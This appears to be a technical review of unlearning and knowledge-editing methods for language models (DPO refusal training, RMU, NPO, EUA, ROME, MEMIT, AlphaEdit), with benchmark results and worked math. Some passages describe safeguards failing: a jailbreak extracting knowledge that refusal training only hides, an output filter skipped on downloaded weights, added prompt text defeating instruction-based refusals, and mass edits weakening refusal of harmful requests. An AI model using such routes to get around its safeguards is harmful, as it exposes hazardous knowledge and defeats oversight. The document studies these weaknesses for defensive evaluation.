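1. They gave the documents to a GPT-4 model and asked for ten multiple-choice questions on each, until they had about 10,000 questions from each of four collections: hazardous biology, harmless biology, hazardous cybersecurity and harmless cybersecurity.
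2. For a hazardous question, the preferred answer was one of 80 refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and the rejected answer was the correct option.
3. For a harmless question, they reversed this, so that the model learned to prefer the correct option to a refusal.
4. They mixed the examples so that half were hazardous, a quarter were harmless, and a quarter were general conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats.

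The harmless questions come from the same fields as the hazardous ones, so the model could not do well in training by refusing everything about biology. Łucki and colleagues also put a random half of the examples into Zephyr's chat format because, in early trials, training in one format had not changed the model's behavior in the other. The model had apparently learned to refuse based more on the prompt's format than on the knowledge involved.

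The evaluation used the standard WMDP scoring, which compares only the four answer letters, so a model cannot hide knowledge by refusing. A model that had only learned to begin with "I'm sorry" would have kept its score, because all four letters would have become less likely together. DPO can lower the score because it also penalizes the rejected answer, which begins with the correct letter. Plain fine-tuning on refusals has no such penalty and would probably have done much worse on this test, as "I don't know" fine-tuning did on TOFU's probability-based measures.

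### Equal forgetting, lower utility

The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing would get about 25 on both tests.

| Model | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64.4 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| NPO with a retain term | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| DPO with refusals | 27.9 | 49.7 |

Refusal training has the lowest score on hazardous biology, but its lead over RMU is only about 25 questions out of 1,273, which could easily be chance. The three methods are practically tied on forgetting but differ widely in utility. Counting only accuracy above the level of guessing, RMU lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 3%, NPO by 18% and refusal training by 25%.

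The comparison is somewhat uneven. DPO and NPO used multiple-choice training questions formatted like those in the test, which probably helped them on the hazardous questions, while RMU used running text. RMU, however, benefited from settings that its developers had chosen for this model. Łucki and colleagues describe their search for settings as limited, so a longer search might have recovered some of the lost utility.

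The effects of refusal training also spread beyond its topic. Łucki and colleagues trained separate models for biology and cybersecurity, and tested each on all three WMDP subjects. The model trained to refuse hazardous biology scored 33.5% on cybersecurity, about the same as the model trained to refuse hazardous cybersecurity (33.7%). It scored 28.6% on chemistry, compared with the 45.8% that Li and colleagues measured for the original Zephyr. The effects of NPO training on biology spread less, leaving scores of 36.9% on cybersecurity and 37.0% on chemistry. A developer might welcome the loss of some hazardous chemistry knowledge, but this model also lost nine points on MMLU, so it may have become worse at technical questions in general.

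Łucki and colleagues then recovered much of the missing knowledge from all three models. They conclude that current unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge, as refusal training does, and question whether unlearning has any practical benefit over refusal training. Their results undermine the claim that RMU removes knowledge that refusal training only hides. But RMU did have a practical benefit in their experiments, since it produced the same forgetting as refusal training with far less damage to general knowledge.

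### Harmless changes to the questions

RMU's advantage in utility depends on how the test questions are written. In the position paper *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made small changes to the questions in popular benchmarks. Other researchers had already shown that determined attackers can defeat unlearning, so this team used only ordinary questions on each benchmark's subject.

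For WMDP, they started from MMLU questions, which an unlearned model should still be able to answer, and replaced a randomly chosen wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the Covid-19 virus and a common term in the texts used for unlearning. They left out questions containing "not" or "except", where the new option might have been correct. The right answer was still there, so the change should have made no difference or made the questions slightly easier, and the original Zephyr did generally improve.

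The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance, and by almost 30 points in college biology. A version of RMU with additional training for robustness did even worse, scoring below chance in every category tested.

Łucki and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They describe RMU as highly sensitive to keywords, with a hazardous term distorting the model's activations for every later token in the prompt. The options in a multiple-choice question come before the answer, so a hazardous term in any of them disrupts the model when it chooses a letter. RMU's MMLU score of 57.1 is therefore a poor guide to its performance on harmless questions that happen to mention a virus. Thaker, Hu and colleagues did not try refusal training on these altered questions, so it might have kept its lower score of 49.7 or collapsed in the same way.

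They did test refusal training on TOFU, using a prompt that joined two questions. The first asked for the name of an author born in Astana on a certain date, whom the model should have forgotten, and the second for the name of an author born in Accra, whom it should still know. The retrained model made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, as one would hope. A model trained using DPO replied "I'm not sure I can help with that" to both. ECO, which corrupts questions that its classifier flags, made the opposite mistake and named both authors.

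Over the full set of paired questions, DPO and ECO both did much worse on questions about the remaining authors than when the same questions were asked alone, usually because they treated the whole prompt as forbidden. Gradient ascent's scores hardly changed, though they were lower to begin with. So refusal training is not very selective either when a prompt mixes forbidden and permitted material, as real prompts often do.

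A method can also score well on these benchmarks by recognizing the test questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of Llama-2-7B to filter hazardous questions. When they trained it on WMDP's documents, it sorted the test questions no better than chance. They then trained it on half of the test questions and tried it on the other half, where it lowered accuracy on hazardous biology to 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%, but lowered accuracy on cybersecurity only to 39.8%. They report this result with caution because a developer would not normally have the test questions. Łucki and colleagues' refusal baseline has a milder form of this advantage, since its training questions imitate the test's format without copying its content.

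These weaknesses affect much of the field. Thaker, Hu and colleagues looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions, and that TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for 31% of the evaluations. Several papers relied only on WMDP, even though Li and colleagues had warned that this could give a false sense of safety. In their position paper, Thaker, Hu and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are limited measures of progress at best and "actively misleading in the worst case". They recommend questions that depend on both forgotten and retained material, hidden test questions in unfamiliar formats, and a clear statement of which users a method is meant to withstand. In the longer run, they would prefer methods with mathematical guarantees.

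*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), which again uses Zephyr-7B, finds a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and preserving general ability. It also cautions that low accuracy on WMDP is not enough to show that a model has forgotten selectively.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues would also reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and call the suppression of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment". If they are right, WMDP measures the task that refusal training was designed for, and RMU, as the newer method, has to be justified against it.

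### The case for removing knowledge

Defenders of unlearning argue that models pick up some hazardous knowledge because developers can hardly find every dangerous passage in trillions of training tokens, much of them web text. If a model only refuses to share this knowledge, a single successful jailbreak can extract it. Developers keep fixing the jailbreaks they know about, but a model is protected against undiscovered ones only if it lacks the knowledge.

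Łucki and colleagues accept this goal, so they left ECO out of their comparison despite its better WMDP scores. They regard ECO as no different from a filter that returns a refusal. They think a test of unlearning has to examine the model's internals or involve a serious adversary, because matching a retrained model's outputs is not enough.

By this standard, some of their results favor unlearning. RMU left less trace of the correct answers in the model's activations than refusal training did. NPO held up better overall than RMU or refusal training, though it reduced the model's utility more than RMU did. They take NPO's robustness as a sign that it changes the weights more deeply. This is some reason to think that better methods could remove knowledge, even if the ones from 2024 mostly did not.

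A developer can also leave hazardous material out of training. In October 2026, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed cyber-related data from the training texts and reinforcement-learning exercises for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81.0%. That is still far above the previous model's 33.3%, as reported in Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

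### Erasing knowledge and refusing as well

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, try to combine erasure and refusal because the two have complementary faults. They make the usual objection to refusal alone, that the knowledge remains in the model. They object to erasure alone because most methods make particular answers less likely without controlling what replaces them. The replacement may be gibberish, a confident falsehood, or the same fact in different words.

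Their own method, energy-based unlearning alignment (EUA), tries to make the model unsure of any answer. It uses a quantity called free energy. If $z_v$ is the raw score a model gives to token $v$ as the next one, the energy is

$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}.$$

Suppose there are only three possible tokens. If their scores are 10, 2 and 1, the energy is about −10.0. If the first score drops to 2, no token clearly leads and the energy rises to about −2.9. Yang and colleagues therefore treat low energy as a sign that the model has the knowledge to answer and high energy as a sign that it lacks it.

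The method adds this penalty to ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{energy}}(w) = \sum_{t \in S_F} \max(m_F - E_w(t),\, 0)^2 + \sum_{t \in S_R} \max(E_w(t) - m_R,\, 0)^2,$$

where $E_w(t)$ is the energy at token $t$. The first term raises the energy on the forget set until it reaches the limit $m_F$, and the second keeps the energy on the retain set below $m_R$. Both limits vary from token to token and come from the original model. To get $m_F$, the method calculates the energy from only the lower-scoring half of the vocabulary, as though the model's preferred half did not exist. To get $m_R$, it uses only the higher-scoring half. Each penalty disappears once the energy passes its limit, which gives training the stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

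High energy alone doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, however. Subtracting 5 from every score raises the energy by 5 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a model could in principle satisfy the penalty without forgetting anything. Accuracy on WMDP did fall, so training must have done more than lower every score equally.

The refusal part works after training. The model drafts an answer, and the system averages the highest energies among the draft's tokens. If the average is above a threshold halfway between the two limits, the system replaces the draft with a refusal. This is an output filter based on the unlearned model's scores. Anyone running downloaded weights could skip this step, which would leave only the erasure as a safeguard.

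Yang and colleagues compared EUA with six erasure methods on Zephyr-7B. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the methods. SatImp is a form of gradient difference that weights some tokens more than others.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Gradient difference | 27.4 | 26.6 | 44.4 |
| NPO | 26.5 | 30.7 | 50.1 |
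| RMU | 25.6 | 28.8 | 49.4 |
| SatImp | 25.5 | 29.6 | 51.5 |
| EUA | 25.7 | 27.4 | 52.6 |

EUA has the best MMLU score after unlearning, but its lead over SatImp is 1.1 points, smaller than the reported spread of about 2.5 for each score. RMU also did unusually badly here. The released RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested scored 57.1 on MMLU, well above EUA, with a biology score only about four points higher. The table includes neither refusal training nor a guardrail, so it does not show whether the combination beats refusal alone on hazardous knowledge.

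For that comparison, Yang and colleagues used TOFU. They count only prompts and filters as refusal methods and class DPO as an erasure method because it changes the weights. They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 20 authors to forget, and combined scores for forgetting, retention and reply quality. EUA came first on every model. Among the older methods, DPO had the worst forgetting score on all six models but the best combined score on four, because its refusals were readable. On Llama-3.1-8B, its replies scored 7.3 for quality, compared with 1.0 for NPO, 0.3 for RMU and 8.7 for EUA. The old refusal baseline therefore looks strong when the measure includes reply quality.

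The guardrail comparison shows the share of questions about forgotten authors that each system detected when run with the same Llama model. The last column shows the result after Yang and colleagues added text designed to undo each protection.

| Method | Ordinary questions | With added text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 77.8% | 31.4% |
| Filter on authors' names | 94.3% | 94.3% |
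| Filter plus a check of the answer | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| EUA | 100% | 100% |

The added text defeated the two methods that rely on the model following instructions but had little or no effect on the filters. The name filter missed a few questions because they don't name the author. Thaker, Hu and colleagues had already fixed most of this problem in 2024 by searching for the name in the answer as well as the question. Their keyword search caught 99.7% of the questions about the 20 authors the model was meant to forget and didn't block any others, so EUA can do only very slightly better on this benchmark.

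## Locating a fact before editing it, and constrained fine-tuning

Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME first look for the weights that store a fact, then calculate a change to only those weights. Constrained fine-tuning is simpler and doesn't need this search.

### Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, wanted to change a model's answer to a question such as who holds the marathon world record while leaving its other answers alone. Ideally, training would lower the loss on the new facts and keep the loss on all other facts about where it was. Checking every other fact during training takes too much computation, so they limited the change in the weights instead. Write $S_M$ for the examples that state the new facts and $w_0$ for the original weights. Constrained fine-tuning solves

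$$\min_{w}\; L(S_M, w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w - w_0 \rVert_\infty \le \delta.$$

The expression on the right is the largest change to any single weight, so no weight may move more than $\delta$ from its starting value. After each training step, the method resets any weight outside this range to the nearest limit. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.0005 and a weight that started at 0.0300 reaches 0.0312, the method sets it to 0.0305.

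Zhu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base, a small model from 2018 that fills in missing words. They first trained it on a large set of facts, and it then got 50.5% of them right. Next, they changed 32 of the facts. When they trained only the last layer without a limit, the model learned 82.5% of the changed facts, but its accuracy on the others fell to 1.1%. With a well-chosen limit, it learned 77.8% and still got 43.4% of the others right. Adding unchanged facts to the training examples gave almost the same average of the two scores.

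The limit worked less well with more edits. With 512 changed facts, the best single layer gave 72.9% on the changed facts but only 21.1% on the others. In each case, Zhu and colleagues picked the $\delta$ that gave the best average on their test.

### Five baselines with similar names

Later papers compare their editing methods with several versions of fine-tuning, most of which train a single layer.

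| Name | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FT | Stops training early but has no explicit limit on the weights |
| FT+L | Adds the cap on the change to each weight |
| FT-W | Replaces the cap with weight decay, a softer penalty |
| FT-L | Trains the layer that ROME would edit, and predicts the whole answer from the last token of the prompt |
| FT-M | Trains the same layer as FT-L, but predicts each token of the answer from the tokens before it |

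*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) defines FT-L and FT-M. The two methods differ when the answer has more than one token. If the new answer is "New York", FT-L makes both "New" and "York" more likely immediately after the prompt, so it does not train the model to write "York" after "New". FT-M trains the model to write "New" after the prompt and then "York" after "New", as ordinary training would. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) calls these objectives "prompt-last" and "target-new".

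Papers do not use the names FT-L and FT-W consistently. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) describes FT-W as a slight variation on FT-L that differs mainly in how it computes the loss. A score for either method is therefore hard to interpret without the exact settings.

### Finding a fact by causal tracing

ROME's search relies on the structure of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer passes a prompt through a stack of layers, computing an activation for each token at each layer. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's activation separately.

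Causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used to look for facts, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. **Clean run.** Record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model mostly loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. **Restored run.** Keep the noise, but replace one activation with its value from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried important information about the fact.

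Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where restoring an activation helps. Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, had completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop.

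They then restored the outputs of the MLP and of attention separately, ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt. There are exceptions, such as the maker of Windows Media Player, for which the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player".

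### How ROME writes one fact

ROME treats part of the MLP as a store of keys and values. The MLP has two weight matrices, and ROME edits the second, $W$. The vector that enters this matrix is the key $k$, which represents the subject, and the vector that comes out is the value $v = Wk$, which represents what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$:

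1. It runs several short random texts that end in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the keys at the last token. This average is $k_*$.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the building does not turn into something else. This step leaves the weights unchanged.
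3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. If the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use and $C = KK^\top$, the new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The first factor in the numerator is the gap between ROME's target value and the current one. The second determines which parts of the key the change responds to, and it favors directions that existing keys use little. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

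A tiny example shows the effect. Suppose keys and values have only two numbers, and $W$ returns every key unchanged. The existing keys are four copies of $(1,0)$ and one of $(0,1)$, so $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new key is $(1,1)$ and its value should be $(1,3)$. At present $W$ gives $(1,1)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and the denominator is 1.25, the result is

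$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.4 & 2.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new key gives exactly $(1,3)$. The value for the common key $(1,0)$ shifts by 0.4, and that for the rare key $(0,1)$ by 1.6. An update that ignored $C$ would shift both by 1. Summed over the five existing keys, the squared error is 3.2 with ROME's update and 5 with the simpler one. ROME's update is called rank-one because every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, here $(0.25, 1)$.

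ROME edits a fact in only one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, changing the model's answer to a question about landmarks in Paris requires a separate edit.

### Fine-tuning against ROME

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements they built for this purpose. An edit counts as reliable if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. Locality is the share of questions about similar subjects on which the true answer stays more probable than the new one. For the Space Needle edit, these questions would be about other places in Seattle. All figures are percentages for single edits.

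| Method | GPT-2 XL: reliability | generalization | locality | GPT-J: reliability | generalization | locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| FT | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| FT+L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Unconstrained fine-tuning spread the new answer to similar subjects, especially in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The cap prevented most of this, but the edits then worked on only about half of the rephrased prompts. ROME did well on both. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from the edited models and were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's as more consistent with the new fact than FT+L's. But they found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent, a difference that did not show up in the automatic measures.

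FT and ROME were almost equally reliable on zsRE, an older benchmark of questions with factual answers. Over 10,000 single edits to GPT-2 XL, reliability was 99.6% for FT and 99.8% for ROME. zsRE tests locality on randomly chosen, unrelated facts, and accuracy on these was 23.2% for FT and 24.2% for ROME. This is a weak test because an edit is more likely to damage facts about subjects similar to the edited one.

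The CounterFact comparison was somewhat uneven because ROME computed its edits with random text in front of the subject or prompt, which should help it generalize, while the fine-tuning baselines used only the bare prompt. This difference probably explains only part of the gap, since ROME's combined score fell only from 89.2 to 86.1 without the random text, still far above FT+L's 66.9. But the comparison does not show how well fine-tuning would do with more varied examples, which later researchers tried.

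### Writing thousands of facts at once

ROME solves for one fact at a time, so each new edit can disturb the previous ones. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to handle thousands of facts together. If the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values, MEMIT adds

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(\lambda C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

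to $W$, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the existing keys. Unlike ROME, this does not force each new value to be exact. It minimizes the total squared error over new and existing facts. In the small example with $\lambda = 1$, the new key would give $(1, 2.11)$ instead of $(1,3)$, but the squared error on the existing keys would fall from 3.2 to about 1.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. It makes a sixth of the required change in the lowest layer, a fifth of what remains in the next, and so on until the last layer, where it makes the rest.

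*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, ROME under an exact constraint and MEMIT under a looser one. When each method edited one fact at a time in a single layer of GPT-J, both had a combined score of 92.34. The paper also derives a version of ROME that handles up to 10,000 edits in one batch and performs much like MEMIT, so the exact constraint does not itself prevent ROME from scaling. The original ROME does badly on large sets of edits largely because it makes them one after another.

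The MEMIT experiments used FT-W as the simple baseline. They also tested MEND, which trains an auxiliary network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. The table shows results for GPT-J after 10,000 edits. All figures are percentages except fluency, which measures the variety of word sequences in the model's text and drops when the text becomes repetitive.

| Method | zsRE: reliability | generalization | locality | CounterFact: reliability | generalization | locality | fluency |
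|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| FT-W | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

On zsRE, MEMIT was clearly the best, but fine-tuning easily beat the other two specialized methods, MEND and ROME, which both left the model with fewer correct answers than before editing. Meng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did better at this scale because it trains on all the facts together instead of one after another, an advantage it shares with MEMIT.

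On CounterFact, FT-W had the highest reliability in the table, but its fluency fell by more than half, which Meng and colleagues describe as "complete generation failure". An edit can therefore make the new answer more probable than the old one and still leave the model unable to write a coherent sentence.

FT-W was also not the strongest possible form of fine-tuning. It trained one layer while MEMIT changed six, and the choice of layer came from experiments with single edits. Meng and colleagues tuned the weight decay only for 10,000 edits, so FT-W's scores for smaller batches are less informative. They argue that one layer had enough capacity because nearly all the CounterFact edits succeeded, but the edits could have succeeded even if fitting them into one layer damaged the model. Fine-tuning was faster, taking 29 minutes for the 10,000 edits, compared with about 7.4 hours for MEMIT and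 12.3 hours for ROME.

### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so every batch may do some damage. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid this trade-off by restricting edits to directions that existing keys do not use. They compute a matrix $P$ that removes from any vector the part lying in the directions in use. Since $PK = 0$, a change of the form $\Delta P$ has no effect on the existing keys:

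$$(W + \Delta P)K = WK.$$

The method then looks for the $\Delta$ that best fits the new facts, with penalties for large changes and for disturbing earlier edits. AlphaEdit computes the projection once per edited layer and can reuse it for every edit.

In the small example, this would be impossible because the existing keys use both available directions. But suppose keys had a third number, 0 in every existing key and 1 in the new one. AlphaEdit could then attach the whole change to the third number and leave every existing value unchanged. If the third number were only 0.1 in the new key, the same change in its value would need weights ten times as large, which the penalty discourages. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies this drawback of the projection, which weakens edits when the new key lies mostly in directions already in use.

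Fang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B with 2,000 facts in sequence and included plain fine-tuning (FT) as a baseline.

| Method | CounterFact: reliability | generalization | locality | fluency | zsRE: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635 | 37.0 |
| FT | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 | 234 | 30.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 449 | 2.0 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437 | 34.6 |
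| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622 | 94.5 |

Fine-tuning again had higher reliability than ROME on both datasets, and than MEMIT on CounterFact, but it generated the most repetitive text. AlphaEdit did far better than all three, but its locality was still 21.6 points below that of the unedited model. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because Fang and colleagues treat directions that those keys use very little as unused.

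Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced the reliability, generalization and locality results on the original models. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance held up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models, which they attribute to differences in architecture. Large numbers of edits also weakened general abilities and the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The projection therefore delays the damage from sequential editing but does not prevent it.

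### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

ROME's success seemed to support causal tracing. Meng and colleagues found that, on average, tracing effects and edit success both peaked in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. But these averages could match even if tracing gave no useful information about any single fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

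They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each one, they traced where the fact seemed to lie and then used ROME to replace it at nine different layers, starting from the original model each time. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement in the new answer's probability:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

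If an edit raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.5. If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, edits would score higher at layers where restoration had recovered more of the correct answer's probability.

Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts also appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits to those facts still worked.

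Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score and compared their $R^2$, the share of the variation that each explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the share by only 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

These figures need careful interpretation because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation must therefore be between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little for rephrased prompts, where the layer alone explained only 27.9% of the variation and including tracing raised this to 30.3%. The same was true for the 74 facts that tracing had placed in just a few layers.

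Hase and colleagues ran the same test on constrained fine-tuning, using one layer and then five adjacent layers. They also varied the task. In one version, they erased a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. In another, called fact forcing, they trained the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject, which closely resembles causal tracing. Each cell shows $R^2$ for the layer alone, then with the tracing effect added.

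| Method | Replacing a fact | Erasing a fact | Fact forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.947 / 0.948 | 0.857 / 0.858 | 0.422 / 0.425 |
| MEMIT, five layers | 0.677 / 0.678 | 0.925 / 0.925 | 0.345 / 0.354 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, one layer | 0.756 / 0.758 | 0.643 / 0.646 | 0.697 / 0.724 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, five layers | 0.775 / 0.777 | 0.698 / 0.700 | 0.634 / 0.666 |

Tracing was no more useful for choosing a layer to fine-tune than for choosing one to edit with ROME. It helped most with fact forcing, where it added about three percentage points for fine-tuning, but this task has little practical use. The erasure result matters more for unlearning because it suggests that knowing where a fact appears to lie hardly helps in deciding which layer to change to remove it. The test does not rank the editing methods, because Hase and colleagues tuned all of them to reach high rewrite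 scores.

Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing useful for understanding models. It helped to reveal that MLPs process information about a subject at the last token of its name, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. But they argue that tracing shows where a model carries information, not where an edit will have the desired effect. They tentatively suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so, so an edit at one layer can override information from others. They tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights. They expect that interpretability research will eventually help with editing.

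Their finding weakens the case for searching before editing, but ROME still outperforms the fine-tuning baselines on CounterFact. That lead may come from how ROME calculates its update or from its use of the last subject token, neither of which requires tracing each fact. A developer can choose the layer by trying several on a small set of edits, as Meng and colleagues did for fine-tuning. Unconstrained fine-tuning worked best at layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, while ROME edited layers 18 and 5, respectively. FT-L trains whichever layer ROME would edit, so papers that use it as their baseline may understate how well fine-tuning works.

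## Edited models tested by ordinary question answering

An edited model may not give the new answer when asked, even if the editing method has near-perfect reliability on CounterFact, as ROME does. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models the way researchers test ordinary question answering, average success fell from about 96% to 38.5%.

### How the usual test raises scores

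Editing tests commonly differ from ordinary question answering in four ways:

- They use the same bare prompt for the edit and the test. In practice, a question often comes with other text, such as an instruction.
- They feed the model the correct answer as it goes, which is called teacher forcing. The model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it got those wrong itself. A model in use has only its own earlier tokens to continue from, so one mistake can cause more.
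- They cut the output to the length of the correct answer and ignore anything the model would have written next.
- They give credit for partial matches. The score is the share of correct tokens, so a wrong first name with the right surname still earns something.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the question is who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the edit supplies the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". In the usual test, treating each name as one token for simplicity, the edited model predicts "Wilhelm" after the question, "Conrad" after "Wilhelm", and "Röntgen" after "Wilhelm Conrad". It scores three out of three, and the test ends there. When the model can write until it stops by itself, it repeats the full name over and over, which counts as a failure in the realistic test.

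Teacher forcing makes no difference in this example because there is no mistake to correct. If the model had started with "Albert", the evaluator would have replaced it with "Wilhelm". The model might then have got "Conrad" and "Röntgen" right and scored two out of three. Without the replacement, it would probably have written "Albert Einstein" and scored zero. Researchers use teacher forcing partly to save computation. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that teacher forcing takes only one pass through the model to predict all the tokens of an answer.

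The realistic test puts "Please answer the question" before each question and lets the model write until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end marker. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the answer is correct, with instructions to reject a correct answer that the model repeats. This is stricter than some users would be, since someone who asked about the Nobel Prize would still learn from a repeated answer that Röntgen won it. Searching the output for the right words instead tends to count wrong answers as right, as Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) found when they checked such matches by hand in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*.

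### QAEdit and the fall in scores

Yang and colleagues also built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three existing datasets: 3,610 from Natural Questions (real Google searches), 11,313 from TriviaQA (trivia websites) and 4,326 from SimpleQA (short factual questions collected by OpenAI). GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which methods such as ROME require, and wrote a paraphrase to test generalization. Unlike CounterFact edits, QAEdit edits correct real mistakes, because each model was edited only on questions it had answered wrongly. This left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model.

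The study tested six methods, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. FT-M, ROME (in a corrected version), MEMIT and MEND change the model's existing weights. WISE and GRACE store edits separately, and a GRACE edit takes effect only when the model's activations for a query are close enough to a stored entry.

The 38.5% average covers all six methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. GRACE and WISE lowered it considerably, succeeding on 1.2% and 21.6% of the questions, while the other four methods averaged 52%. The new questions explain little of the fall, since average reliability across all three models tested also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

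To find the cause, Yang and colleagues varied the parts of the test, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table arranges their results so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
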